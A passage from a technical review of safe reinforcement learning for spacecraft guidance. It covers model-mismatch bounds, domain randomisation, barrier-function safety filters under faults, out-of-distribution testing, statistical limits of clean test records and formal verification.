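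4. $V$ lies between 0 and $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, and the laws disagree about at most $\varepsilon$ of the probability. The second part is therefore at most $\gamma\,\varepsilon\,c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$.
5. Together these give $\Delta \le \gamma\Delta + \gamma\,\varepsilon\,c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, and so

$$\Delta \le \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon\,c_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $c_{\max} = 1$, the bound is 99. The highest possible discounted cost is 100, so a policy that never broke the constraint in the simulator could break it at almost every step in flight and still satisfy the bound.

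This is a version of the simulation lemma, a standard result that *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) also proves using total variation. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that it is too pessimistic. The derivation allows $P'$ to misplace a fresh 1% of the probability at every step, until the total passes 100%. Lobel and Parr instead track the share of probability on which the two laws still agree, which is at least $(1-\varepsilon)^t$ after $t$ steps. For costs, their result becomes

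$$\Delta \le c_{\max}\left[\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}\right].$$

| Discount factor | Simple bound | Lobel and Parr's bound | Highest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.83 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 49.7 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 9,990 | 909 | 1,000 |

(All rows use $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $c_{\max} = 1$.)

The bound is useful for short tasks but nearly worthless for long ones. Lobel and Parr also prove that no tighter bound is possible without further assumptions, using a two-state example that reaches it. In a spacecraft version of the example, the simulated craft stays in a good state forever, but the real one has a 1% chance at each step of entering a bad state. It then breaks the rule at every later step, much as a spacecraft might after a valve jams permanently.

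With $\gamma = 0.99$, keeping the increase below 0.1 requires an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.00001. Even a slight physical error can push $\varepsilon$ above that. If the spacecraft's speed after each step follows a normal distribution, moving the mean by 2.5% of the standard deviation makes $\varepsilon$ about 0.01. In a simulator without noise, even the smallest error in thrust makes $\varepsilon$ equal to 1, because the two laws give different next states with certainty. The actual cost may hardly change in such cases, but the bound can't establish that, so it has to be tested.

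A one-step shield degrades more gradually. If it permits actions with less than a 5% risk of a violation at the next step, a shift of $\varepsilon = 0.01$ raises that risk to at most 6%. The extra risk still accumulates over many decisions.

Designers can also train for the worst case, by requiring the budget to hold under every transition law in an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$:

$$\max_\pi \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}} J_R^P(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{P \in \mathcal{U}} J_C^P(\pi) \le b$$

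*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) takes this approach and describes the field as relatively underexplored. The computation is manageable mainly for rectangular sets, where the worst law can vary independently from state to state. For other sets, even evaluating a policy is NP-hard in general, according to *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Rectangular sets make the controller cautious because they include implausible spacecraft, such as one whose thruster is weak at 50 metres, strong at 49 and weak again at 48. Lu and colleagues found no explicit formulation of this kind among the spacecraft studies they selected for comparison.

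### Domain randomisation

Most designers use a simpler remedy, domain randomisation. At the start of each training episode, the program draws physical parameters $\phi$, such as mass and thrust, from a range $\Phi$. It then runs the episode and updates the policy as usual. According to *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025), the policy should work on the real system if the true parameters lie inside $\Phi$.

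That condition is not quite enough for a constraint, because training still averages over $\Phi$. Suppose thrust varies evenly between 50% and 100% of its normal value, and a policy never breaks a rule when thrust is above 55% but breaks it once per episode when thrust is lower. The policy would average 0.1 violations per episode, which meets a budget of 0.1, but a spacecraft stuck at 52% thrust would break the rule on every flight. Recording violations separately for each part of the thrust range would reveal this.

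The range also covers only the parameters that someone chose to vary. In *PINGU*, Marsal I Castan, Uchida and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for a 25 kg robot that floats on air bearings over a flat floor. They varied its mass, centre of mass, and a constant outside force and torque. On the real robot, with its two arms swinging, the heading error was 0.035 radians, almost the same as in the randomised simulation, but the position error was 8.9 cm, compared with 1.6 cm in simulation.

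One likely cause is that the robot's thrusters share a gas supply, so each pushes less when several fire at once. No choice of mass or constant force reproduces this effect. Marsal I Castan and colleagues also suspect that the policy's slow rate of ten decisions per second contributes.

Randomisation does not always improve a policy's success rate. In *SmallSatSim* (2026), varying thrust and disturbances during training raised the success rate of SAC policies from 88.0% to 96.6% under combined disturbances, while PPO policies succeeded every time with or without randomisation.

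### Policies with memory

A policy that observes only the spacecraft's current position and velocity cannot determine how strong the thruster is. After training on a range of thrusters, it has to brake the same way with all of them, perhaps braking early even when the thruster works normally. A recurrent policy keeps a summary of its past observations. If the spacecraft slows down less than it should after a command, the policy can infer that the thruster is weak and brake earlier next time.

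Lu and colleagues describe recurrent policies that Gaudet and colleagues trained to land on Mars with random engine failures and on asteroids with unknown dynamics. The policies' weights stay fixed in flight and only their memory changes, so they adapt best to the kinds of change they were trained on. This means memory can add to randomised training but not replace it.

A policy also needs time to infer a fault. Suppose a spacecraft should brake at 0.01 m/s² but manages only 0.005. After four seconds, it is 0.02 m/s faster than expected, which is twice a typical measurement error of 0.01 m/s. A spacecraft closing at 0.4 m/s will have travelled almost 1.6 metres by then. If the thruster failed while it was off, the policy has no evidence of the fault until braking begins. A short test firing far from the target would provide that evidence earlier.

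### Faulty actuators and sensors

The same weakened thruster can defeat a safety filter. A spacecraft closing on a target at 0.4 m/s and braking at 0.01 m/s² stops in

$$\frac{0.4^2}{2 \times 0.01} = 8 \text{ metres}.$$

Suppose a spacecraft needs 8 metres to stop, and its filter starts braking 10 metres from the target. The spare 2 metres are enough to cover a loss of up to 20% of the thruster's force. If the thruster loses half its force, the spacecraft needs 16 metres to stop, but the filter still starts braking at 10, so the spacecraft hits the target at about 0.24 m/s.

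A robust barrier function includes the worst expected disturbance from the start. For a constraint on distance, Breeden and Panagou add the largest possible speed error $w_v$ to the closing speed and subtract the largest disturbance $w_a$ from the available braking. Ignoring gravity, the required distance becomes

$$d \ge \frac{(v + w_v)^2}{2(a - w_a)}.$$

The table applies this to the example.

| Braking held in reserve | Allowance for speed error | Braking starts at | Speed allowed 10 m away |
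|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 8 m | 0.45 m/s |
| 20% | None | 10 m | 0.40 m/s |
| 50% | None | 16 m | 0.32 m/s |
| 50% | 0.02 m/s | 17.6 m | 0.30 m/s |

The last filter still works if the thruster loses half its force, but it makes every healthy spacecraft that uses it approach more slowly. The proof covers only losses within the chosen bounds. If the thruster loses 60% of its force, the spacecraft needs 20 metres to stop and the guarantee no longer holds.

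A safety margin can restrict a spacecraft far more if the method of building it suits the mission badly. Breeden and Panagou simulated a satellite with a weak engine flying past Ceres (radius 476 km). Their simplest barrier requires one braking rate that the satellite can achieve everywhere in the safe set. Gravity at the surface is about 2,800 times stronger than the engine's thrust, so this barrier had to keep the satellite 36,300 km from the centre. A more elaborate barrier, which simulates an evasive manoeuvre from the current state, let the satellite approach as far as the surface. But the proof for that barrier covers only unknown forces, and Breeden and Panagou know of no way to extend it to velocity errors.

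A filter can also make the control loop more fragile. *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (2026) tests a filter that limits an aircraft's pitch rate. The filter enforced the limit, but while it was active the loop lost all its gain and phase margins, which measure how far an actuator's strength or delay can change before the loop becomes unstable. A filter that passes a test with a healthy actuator may make the loop unstable with a slightly different one, and faults tend to occur when the filter is intervening heavily.

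Sensor faults make the filter's estimate of the spacecraft's position unreliable. If a range sensor reads 3 metres too long, braking starts 3 metres late. If engineers know the error never exceeds 3 metres, they can add 3 metres to the margin. The error from a broken sensor has no such limit, so the spacecraft needs a second, independent measurement to detect the failure, and a response that doesn't rely on the broken sensor.

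### A combined approach under growing faults

Tammam (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Satellite Guidance and Control*, combined randomisation with a filter and tested both under faults that worsened over time. The simulated satellite weighs 0.5 kg and starts up to 25 metres from its target, pointing up to 60° away from it. It has to come within 1 metre of the target and point within 2.5° of it. One policy controls its position and another controls its orientation.

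The randomisation is adaptive. Training starts with a fixed distance of 10 metres and a maximum thrust of 0.1 newtons. Whenever the average reward is high enough, the program widens the range of one parameter, chosen at random. If the reward falls too low, the program pauses the widening. The ranges eventually reach 0 to 25 metres and 0.05 to 0.25 newtons.

The filter uses relaxed barrier conditions, which the command may violate, as in Dunlap and colleagues' inspection task. A shortfall, or slack, of $\delta$ adds $1000\,\delta^2$ to the quantity that the filter minimises, so a solution exists even when a weak actuator cannot meet the original condition. The constraints limit speed to 0.5 m/s and rotation to 5° per second. Once the satellite is close to its target, they also keep it from drifting away. The filter ran during training, which penalised each correction.

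Tammam compared three controllers in 100 trials each. One trained on the full parameter ranges from the start, one used adaptive randomisation, and one used adaptive randomisation with the filter. In the fault test, the satellite started at rest at its target. After 25 seconds, noise and delay in its sensors and actuators began to grow.

| | Full range from the start | Adaptive | Adaptive with filter |
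|---|---|---|---|
| Final position error, normal conditions | 0.05 m | 0.17 m | 0.13 m |
| Time to reach position, normal conditions | 21.8 s | 24.1 s | 36.4 s |
| Average peak speed, normal conditions | 0.77 m/s | 0.92 m/s | 0.44 m/s |
| Final position error, growing faults | About 400 m on average, up to 1,000 m | Below 60 m | About 5 m on average, below 10 m |
| Final pointing error, growing faults | Above 150° in some trials | Often above 50° | About 20° on average, up to 50° |

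The filtered controller performed far better than the others under faults, but it only limited the effects of the failure and did not complete the task. Its errors of 5 metres and 20° were five times the allowed distance and eight times the allowed angle. The satellite could not have got 5 metres away without also breaking the constraint against drifting off, which the slack in the relaxed barrier permits. A relaxed barrier therefore does not guarantee that the spacecraft stays inside the safe set.

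The randomised parameters did not include noise or delay, and the policies trained on perfect observations, so the fault test was outside the training range for all three controllers. The large gap between the first two controllers suggests that gradually widening the training range can help even outside that range, though the method does not guarantee this.

The third result comes from the policy and filter together. The filter never intervened under normal conditions, but under faults it changed about 75% of the position commands and nearly all of the attitude commands. Switching the filter off only under normal conditions would therefore not have shown whether the policy depended on it. Tammam did not fly the third policy without its filter or add the filter to the second policy, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from training with the filter.

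### New tasks and rules written after training

Most masks and filters still work when the task changes, because they restrict commands regardless of the goal. But some rules contain assumptions about the old task. For example, a collision filter that keeps an inspection satellite 15 metres from its target will also prevent it from docking. Engineers then have to replace the rule for the final approach, and the safety proof for the old rule doesn't apply to the new one.

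Retraining the policy for a new task can also weaken constraints it had learned to follow. Lu and colleagues recommend checking updated policies for violations of established constraints and for the loss of abilities confirmed in earlier tests. A limit that never mattered in a short task, such as battery charge, may matter in a longer one.

Rules can change while the task stays the same. Barma, Sanneboyina and Yadav (2026), in *Glass Box at Orbit*, argue that software must check certain rules at run time because training cannot encode them. Whether a satellite may run an image-recognition job depends on its power, temperature and radiation exposure at that moment. These conditions change throughout the orbit, but training ends before launch. A job that is harmless in full sunlight may be dangerous just before the satellite enters Earth's shadow with a low battery.

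The Glass Box system compares each proposed action with six rules. Four require a power surplus of at least 0.5 watts, a temperature between −20 and 70 °C, a collision probability below 1 in 10,000 and a battery charge above 20%. The other two limit the risk of radiation errors and the uncertainty of the network's prediction. If an action breaks a rule, the system blocks it or substitutes a safe default, depending on how serious the violation is.

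The argument that a policy cannot learn a constraint goes too far for a rule such as "keep the battery above 20%", which stays the same throughout the orbit while only the charge changes. A policy that observes its battery charge can learn to act on it. Reed and colleagues' imaging policy mostly kept to the battery and wheel limits once its training included them. It still broke them occasionally, which is a good reason to check the limits at run time, but shows only that learning them is unreliable, not that it is impossible.

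The argument does apply to a rule written after training. If the battery ages and operators raise the minimum charge to 40%, the network will keep acting on the old limit. Designers can partly prepare for this by making the minimum an input and varying it during training, so that operators can later choose any value in the range used in training. A rule about something the network doesn't observe, such as a ban on transmitting over a certain region, needs either retraining or an external check. For a simple rule, the external check is much quicker to change than the network.

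Radiation is another reason to use separate checks. It can flip bits in the network's stored weights and damage whatever rules the network has learned. A checker with its own memory can still catch the resulting bad commands if its inputs are correct.

Checking the present state is not always enough, as the worked example in Barma and colleagues' paper shows. The satellite has 4.20 watts of solar power and a load of 3.70 watts, and it is three minutes from Earth's shadow. An image-recognition job would add 0.52 watts, so Glass Box postpones it by six minutes, supposedly until the satellite is back in sunlight. But six minutes later, the satellite would be three minutes into the shadow, which typically lasts about half an hour in such an orbit, and would have no solar power. Barma and colleagues expect more than 4.5 watts then, while the rule requires at least 4.72.

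A second check would presumably stop the job again, so the mistake need not drain the battery. But it shows that a run-time system has to predict power as well as measure it. Barma and colleagues simulate the whole satellite and report no hardware measurements. They also acknowledge that the six rules are specific to one mission.

### Hazards that no constraint mentions

Let $D$ be the set of states in which the spacecraft causes or suffers harm. Obeying the constraints prevents harm only if the admissible set $S_\varphi$ and $D$ do not overlap. When people overlook a hazard, part of $D$ lies inside $S_\varphi$, and none of the methods covers those states. They don't count against the budget, the mask allows commands that lead to them, and the filter leaves those commands unchanged. Domain randomisation doesn't help either if the simulator cannot represent the harm.

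Obeying one constraint can cause a harm that no constraint covers. When a chaser spacecraft brakes close to its target, it fires its thrusters towards the target, and the exhaust can push the target or contaminate its solar panels. If the constraints cover only distance and speed, a filter that enforces the speed limit will command these firings. A wider safety margin might reduce the damage by making the chaser brake farther away, but only by luck.

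Safe mode is a spacecraft's general response to unexpected faults, in which it charges its batteries and tries to contact the ground. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) calls this a rudimentary form of runtime assurance. Software can trigger safe mode without knowing the cause of a fault, as long as something measurable goes wrong, such as a falling voltage. But if a chaser's exhaust slowly coats another satellite's panels, the chaser may have no such symptom, so safe mode may not trigger.

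The response must also be safe for the spacecraft's position at the time. A chaser 20 metres from its target and drifting towards it at 0.1 m/s will reach it in 200 seconds, possibly while still waiting for instructions. Dunlap and colleagues' rule against drifting into the target after a loss of thrust covers this case, whether the thrusters stop because of a jammed valve, a software crash or a fault nobody has thought of. Constraints that forbid a consequence can cover many unknown causes, but only if someone has listed that consequence.

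## Testing a constrained policy on situations absent from training

A policy can obey its constraints in thousands of test runs without meeting anything new if the test cases come from the same ranges as the training cases. Lu and colleagues sort 203 papers by the main kind of evidence each offers. They place 52 in a class that combines randomised simulations with tests outside the training conditions, and 131 in a class for simplified or unspecified simulations and other cases. Papers in both classes may report a safe policy, so a reader has to check how the test cases relate to the training cases.

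### Recording and holding out conditions

Engineers first need a record of what the policy met in training. For the docking task of Hamilton and colleagues, the record and a test plan could look like this:

| Quantity | In training | In the test |
|---|---|---|
| Starting speed towards the target | 0 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 m/s |
| Starting distance | 100–150 m | 160, 170, 180 and 190 m |
| Thrust | 100% | 90%, 80% and so on downwards |
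| Error in measured distance | None | 1, 2 and 3 m |

No run starts with the chaser in violation of the speed limit, because all the starting speeds are below 0.41 m/s, the limit at 100 metres. Halving the thrust would be the same test as doubling the mass, because the Clohessy–Wiltshire equations contain only the ratio of thrust to mass.

Engineers should record how often training used each part of a range, as well as the range itself. If training varies the thrust between 50% and 100% but 99% of the episodes use more than 90%, the policy gets little training with weak thrusters. Engineers should also log the states the policy reached. A chaser that always starts at rest may never fly at 0.4 m/s when it is 140 metres from the target, and a filter that was active in training will have kept the policy away from unsafe states.

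Some conditions should be left out of training and used only for testing. A new random seed produces different cases from the same ranges, which can reveal that a policy has memorised its training cases but not how it performs under an unfamiliar fault. If training covers the failure of any single thruster, the held-out conditions could include the failure of two at once. *LeLaR* (2025), which presents an attitude controller for a small satellite, notes that neural networks tend to interpolate well but fail at extrapolation. For a policy trained at 70% and 80% thrust, 40% is therefore a much harder test than 75%.

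Held-out conditions become a weaker test each time engineers use them to choose a policy. If engineers try twenty policies on them and keep the best, they have chosen a policy that suits those conditions, and they need new conditions for the final test.

### Extending a condition until a constraint breaks

Lowering the thrust in small steps until the controller breaks a constraint shows how much margin it has, while a single test at 50% thrust shows only whether it passes. Lu and colleagues describe two studies in which performance fell as conditions got harder. Zavoli and Federici's policy for interplanetary flight usually succeeded when the engine missed one thrust step, but did worse when it missed several. Wu and colleagues trained a policy to move two robot arms to a fixed target. It could also follow a moving target, but succeeded less often at higher target speeds. Both results are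 about task success, but the same method works for constraints.

When a policy violates a constraint, engineers need to know whether any controller could have satisfied it. The docking chaser needs only about 1% of its thrust to stay within the speed limit at 100 metres, so if a policy starts exceeding the limit at 50% thrust, the violation was avoidable.

Other spacecraft have much less force to spare. Elkins, Sood and Rumpf (2020), in *Autonomous Spacecraft Attitude Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy that picks one torque at a time, of at most 0.5 newton-metres about a single axis. The torque acts for one simulation step out of every 21, so its average is at most

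$$\frac{0.5}{21} \approx 0.024 \text{ newton-metres}.$$

At this control rate, no policy can hold the spacecraft steady against a constant disturbance stronger than that, so a test with a larger disturbance would measure the limits of the actuators rather than the performance of the network.

### Searching for the worst case

Changing one condition at a time misses dangerous combinations, such as a fast approach with a weak thruster. One remedy is to test extreme values together. *Autonomous Six-Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Docking Maneuvers via Reinforcement Learning* (2020) simulates the Apollo manoeuvre in which the command module turned around and docked with the lunar module. The policy trained on 600,000 episodes with random starting conditions. The researchers tested it on all $2^7 = 128$ combinations of the lowest and highest values of seven starting variables: one distance, three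 velocities and three rates of rotation.

Random sampling almost never produces a case in which every variable is near an extreme of its range. If seven variables are sampled independently and uniformly, the chance that all of them fall in the outermost 5% at either end of their ranges is $0.1^7$, or one in ten million.

The extremes are the worst cases only if danger grows steadily towards the ends of each range. A sideways speed, for example, may be harmless when low, cause a collision at a medium value and carry the chaser safely past its target when high. The number of combinations of extremes also doubles with each added variable and exceeds a million with twenty variables.

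A search program can look inside the ranges as well. Let $\xi$ stand for one test case, meaning a starting state together with a set of physical parameters, and let $\Xi$ be all the cases under consideration. The program tries to find

$$\min_{\xi \in \Xi}\; \min_{t,\,i}\; \varphi_i\big(s_t(\xi)\big),$$

the smallest margin that any constraint reaches at any step. Margins in metres and in degrees are not comparable, so engineers should either rescale them or search separately for each constraint. A simple version of the search has four steps:

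1. Run several hundred random cases and record the smallest margin in each.
2. Keep the tenth of the cases with the smallest margins.
3. Draw new cases close to these and run them.
4. Repeat until a margin becomes negative or the margins stop shrinking.

One failing case disproves the claim that the policy always obeys its constraints. A search for failures does not give a violation rate, because it deliberately selects bad cases, and a search that finds no failures may have missed them. Engineers should run the search once on the policy alone and once on the policy with its filter, since the two may fail in different situations. The filter may correct the policy's worst case but still fail where its model of the spacecraft is wrong.

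### What to measure in each run

To test whether a policy depends on its filter in new situations, engineers need to run it in both familiar and new conditions, with the filter on and off in each. Testing only in familiar conditions is not enough, because a filter such as Tammam's may intervene only when faults appear.

Evaluators should record task and constraint results separately for each run, including the size and duration of the largest violation. For constraints on expected cost, Lu and colleagues recommend reporting the violations in individual runs alongside the average.

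The test program also has to check for constraint violations often enough to catch brief ones. Herrmann and Schaub (2022), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods for the Earth-Observing Satellite Scheduling Problem*, simulate a satellite that chooses every six minutes between imaging, downlinking, charging and slowing its reaction wheels. A run fails if the battery is empty, a wheel reaches its maximum speed or the data storage is full, but the program checks for these failures only at the end of each interval. A run would therefore pass if a wheel reached its maximum speed in the third minute and slowed down by the sixth. The simulator advances one second at a time, so more frequent checks would be easy to add.

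### What a clean record proves

Suppose that every run has the same unknown probability $p$ of a violation and that the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no violation in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a policy completes 1,000 test runs without a violation, the 95% upper bound on its violation rate is about 0.3%. A policy with that rate would have a 95% chance of at least one violation in its next 1,000 runs, so the test would not be enough for an operator who plans thousands of manoeuvres.

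| Violation rate to rule out | Runs needed with no violation | Runs needed with one violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | About 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | About 47,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | About 4.7 million |

The last column shows that a test with a single violation is still useful if engineers report the violation and run more cases. If they correct the policy instead, they cannot repeat the same runs and report no violations, because the corrected policy is a new one and they have already used the old cases to improve it.

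The decisions within a run are not independent, because one mistake affects the decisions after it. A thousand runs of 300 decisions therefore count as 1,000 trials, not 300,000. If researchers train ten policies and test each 100 times, they have 1,000 runs for the training method but only 100 for each policy. If a policy has no violations in its 100 runs, the upper bound on its violation rate is about 3%.

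The bound also applies only to the mixture of conditions in the test. Suppose 1,000 clean runs vary the thrust evenly between 50% and 100%. About 100 of them fall between 50% and 55%, so the bound for a spacecraft in that band is again about 3%. If engineers want ten such bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, each one rises to about 5%. The test gives no bound for a spacecraft with 45% thrust.

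Rare faults need their own runs for the same reason. If an engine fails on 1% of flights, a policy that always crashes after a failure still succeeds on 99% of flights. In a test of 300 random flights, there is a 5% chance that no engine fails, and the policy would then have a perfect record. It is better to test healthy and failed engines separately and combine the two violation rates, $r_{\text{healthy}}$ and $r_{\text{failed}}$, afterwards. If a fraction $q$ of engines fails, the overall rate is

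$$(1-q)\,r_{\text{healthy}} + q\,r_{\text{failed}}.$$

If the estimate of $q$ later changes, engineers can update the overall rate without repeating the simulations.

Safe test results do not explain why a controller was safe. Lu and colleagues describe a simulated space robot, developed by Dong and colleagues, that followed tumbling targets and never collided with them in tests, although it had no explicit mechanism for avoiding collisions. Such a design gives no reason to expect the same result with a target that tumbles differently.

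### What formal verification adds

Formal verification replaces samples with a proof that covers every state in a region. Consider a very small policy for the end of a docking approach. It takes the distance $d$ in metres and the closing speed $v$ in metres per second, and outputs a force in newtons, which is positive towards the target:

$$u = 0.05 - \max(0,\; 2v - 0.01d)$$

An engineer wants to prove that the policy brakes whenever the chaser is 20 to 30 metres away and closing at 0.20 to 0.24 m/s.

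1. In this region, $2v$ lies between 0.40 and 0.48, and $0.01d$ lies between 0.20 and 0.30.
2. Their difference therefore lies between 0.10 and 0.28. It is always positive, so the maximum leaves it unchanged.
3. The force lies between −0.23 and −0.05 newtons, so the policy brakes in every one of these states.

Verification tools can apply the same reasoning to larger networks, one layer at a time. The intervals tend to widen with each layer, so a tool may fail to prove a true statement. It can then divide the region into smaller pieces and try again, which takes more computation.

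The proof above establishes a property of the network but does not guarantee a safe docking. Suppose the 12 kg chaser is 20.2 metres away and closing at 0.24 m/s, just within the speed limit. The policy brakes with about 0.23 newtons, as the proven property requires. The docking region begins 20 centimetres ahead, and the chaser enters it at about 0.22 m/s, which counts as a crash. Full thrust would have slowed it to 0.16 m/s.

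A closed-loop property covers the network and the spacecraft's motion together. To prove one, a tool can compute a set $R_t$ that contains every state the spacecraft could be in at step $t$:

$$R_{t+1} \supseteq \{\, f(s, \pi(s), w) \;:\; s \in R_t,\; w \in W \,\}$$

Here, $f$ is the model of the motion, $\pi(s)$ is the policy's command and $W$ is the set of disturbances considered in the proof. If none of the sets contains a forbidden state, every flight from the starting region obeys the constraint up to the last step computed. The sets include some states that the spacecraft cannot reach, and this excess can grow at every step, so long manoeuvres are hard to verify. Another approach is to find a region of safe states that no trajectory leaves, which covers all later steps.

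A fault can also affect the two kinds of proof differently. If the thruster loses half its force, the small policy still commands braking throughout its region, because its commands depend only on the network's weights and inputs. A closed-loop proof no longer applies unless $W$ includes that loss. If the distance sensor is wrong, the network may receive inputs from outside the region the engineer checked, and then neither proof applies.

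Verifying a controller that has a safety filter can be easier than verifying the network itself. If the filter is supposed to correct any command, a verification tool can replace $\pi(s)$ with every command the policy could output and check that the filtered result is always safe. This proof would hold even for an untrained network, but it would not show that the spacecraft ever completes its task.

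Lu and colleagues call for clearly distinguishing properties of the network from properties of the complete spacecraft. They mention a study by Yang and colleagues that applies formal network verification to rendezvous guidance. The study was run on a workstation, without spacecraft hardware.

### Simulated spacecraft in new situations

In *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Safe Satellite Docking* (2023), Dunlap, Mote and colleagues trained policies to dock in two dimensions under a speed limit that depends on distance. Lu and colleagues report that Dunlap's team compared four filter designs with penalty-only training and with training without a filter, and that the tests included points outside the training region. The comparison included the constraint itself, but Lu and colleagues give no violation rates.

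Those points were new to the policy, so the study tests whether the policy generalises to new positions. The filter works from a formula that does not depend on where the policy trained, so for the filter, the study checks only that the calculation works at those points. The chaser moved according to the same linear equations as before, and the study does not cover a weak thruster or a faulty sensor.

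Elkins and colleagues report that their earlier attitude controller adapted to external disturbances absent from its training. Lu and colleagues add that the researchers also tested it on a spacecraft configuration it had not trained on. Both accounts describe how well the policy controlled the spacecraft's orientation, but neither includes a count of constraint violations. In the later study by Elkins and colleagues, the simulator ends a run if the spacecraft turns faster than 0.5 radians per second (about 29° per second), so violations of this limit would be easy to count. Reporting how often disturbances cause them, alongside pointing accuracy, would show whether the policy also stays within a safe rate.

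The policy in the best-known experiment on engine failure during a Mars landing was trained on the same kinds of failure it was tested on, although such failures are a common example of adaptation to the unexpected. In Gaudet, Linares and Furfaro's *Adaptive Guidance and Integrated Navigation with Reinforcement Meta-Learning* (2019), half of the episodes begin with a failure that halves the available thrust in one horizontal direction and divides the vertical thrust by 1.5. The researchers wanted each failure to occur often during training, so the policy only had to infer which failure, if any, it had in a given run.

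They compared recurrent policies whose memory they had trained over 1, 20 or 60 steps:

| Memory | Distance from the landing point, average / worst | Landing speed, average / worst |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.9 m / 511.2 m | 0.96 / 42.88 m/s |
| 20 steps | 0.3 m / 1.2 m | 0.98 / 1.15 m/s |
| 60 steps | 0.3 m / 1.3 m | 1.00 / 1.16 m/s |

The averages in the first row look almost as good as those in the other rows, although at least one lander hit the ground at more than 150 km/h. The policies with longer memory landed safely and used about as much fuel as they did without a failure. *Adaptive Guidance with Reinforcement Meta-Learning* (2019) reports an earlier version of the experiment, in which a policy without memory came close to a safe landing, while a conventional guidance law failed catastrophically.

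The experiment measures two of the things a safety constraint would cover, the worst landing speed and the steepness of the final approach, which was at least 87° for the policies with longer memory. Testing unseen failures would take only small changes, such as making the engine fail halfway down instead of at the start, or lose more thrust than it ever did in training.

For Earth-observing satellites, the number of targets in an area is an obvious quantity to vary. Herrmann and Schaub trained networks on schedules produced by a search algorithm and compared the networks with a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of schedules by recombining them. Lu and colleagues report that the networks' advantage shrank at target densities outside the training range. The comparison measured schedule quality. A denser region could also make a satellite turn more often and store more data, and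 a score for completed images would not show how close its wheels or storage came to their limits.

Herrmann and Schaub's 2022 study is better suited to measuring violations because it treats an empty battery, a saturated wheel and full storage as failures. It tests the networks on orbits and dates outside their training ranges, chosen to represent a launch that misses its intended orbit and a satellite still operating months after the network's training.

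A policy can also be tested on a larger group of spacecraft than it was trained on. Jiang, Qu and Deng (2026) train networks to rearrange a cluster of different satellites, with one network directing others. Lu and colleagues report that the method completed most of its tasks under simulated faults and transferred to larger clusters, but this result is again about task completion. In operation, a check also applies energy and collision rules to each action, so any safety result would reflect the networks and the check together.

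In *Single-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Scalable Earth-Observing Satellite Constellation Operations*, Herrmann, Stephenson and Schaub train a policy on one satellite and then install it on every satellite in a constellation. Limits on each satellite's battery and storage carry over because each satellite still manages only its own resources. A rule about the whole group, such as a minimum distance between satellites, would be absent from training and would need a separate test.

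Lu and colleagues also describe a study of attitude control during atmospheric re-entry. Varying the dynamics in training improved the learned policies across the sampled conditions, but a hybrid of learned and conventional control did better in cases outside the training distribution. A designer who saw only the first result might have chosen a learned policy over the hybrid, even for a mission likely to meet such cases.

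### Evidence from a drone

Drone experiments can provide evidence by analogy. A drone moves much faster than a docking spacecraft and has to work against gravity, but its controller may be trained with similar methods and have similar limits on position.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a simulated quadrotor to follow a vertical loop that would take it through a ceiling at 3 metres. The policy has to follow the loop as closely as it can without crossing the ceiling. In another experiment, the researchers also forbade the drone to move more than 1 metre to either side. They report that none of the sampled episodes violated any of the three limits, for any training seed.

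The side limits changed the layout, but the policy trained with them. In this design, a simple feedback controller operates in a region around a hovering position, and that region has to lie inside all the limits. The researchers recalculated the region for the new limits, so that it reached at most 0.6 metres sideways and 0.5 metres up or down. They then retrained the policy, which took about 14 hours for the second phase alone. The result is good evidence that the method can handle several constraints at once, but it doesn't show what the finished policy would do if a wall moved or the motors lost power.

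### Policies alone and policies with filters

The tests of policies alone suggest that a policy can perform well in a new situation, but that a low violation rate in training does not reliably predict a low rate elsewhere. For example, the two-armed servicer of Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues exceeded its rotation limit far more often when its target tumbled faster than in training. Many other studies would have missed such an increase because they measured only whether the spacecraft completed its task.

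Filters and shields can make up for a large gap in a policy's training if their own model still matches the spacecraft. In the clearest case, Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub trained an imaging policy with practically unlimited battery and wheel capacity, and it survived the 90-orbit test only with a shield. The shields used rules for a satellite with ordinary limits, so they already covered the situation that was new to the policy.

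The growing faults in Tammam's study, by contrast, affected the information and actuators that the filter relied on, and the filter only limited the damage. The filter's barrier conditions were relaxed, so the result does not show how a filter with strict conditions would have performed.

An informative next experiment would repeat Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub's unshielded tests on degraded satellites, but with a shield computed for a healthy satellite. It would measure how much the shield still protects the satellite when the situation is new to the policy and the shield's model is wrong.

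## What laboratory and flight tests have shown

Few learned spacecraft controllers have left the simulator. Lu and colleagues sort their 203 papers by where the researchers tested the policy. A paper that fits several classes goes into whichever comes first in this table:

| Test setting | Papers |
|---|---|
| In orbit | 3 |
| Physical testbed | 4 |
| Closed loop with spacecraft hardware on the ground | 5 |
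| Embedded processor or flight software | 2 |
| Randomised simulation, or simulation outside the training conditions | 52 |
| High-fidelity simulation | 6 |
| Simplified or unspecified simulation, and other cases | 131 |

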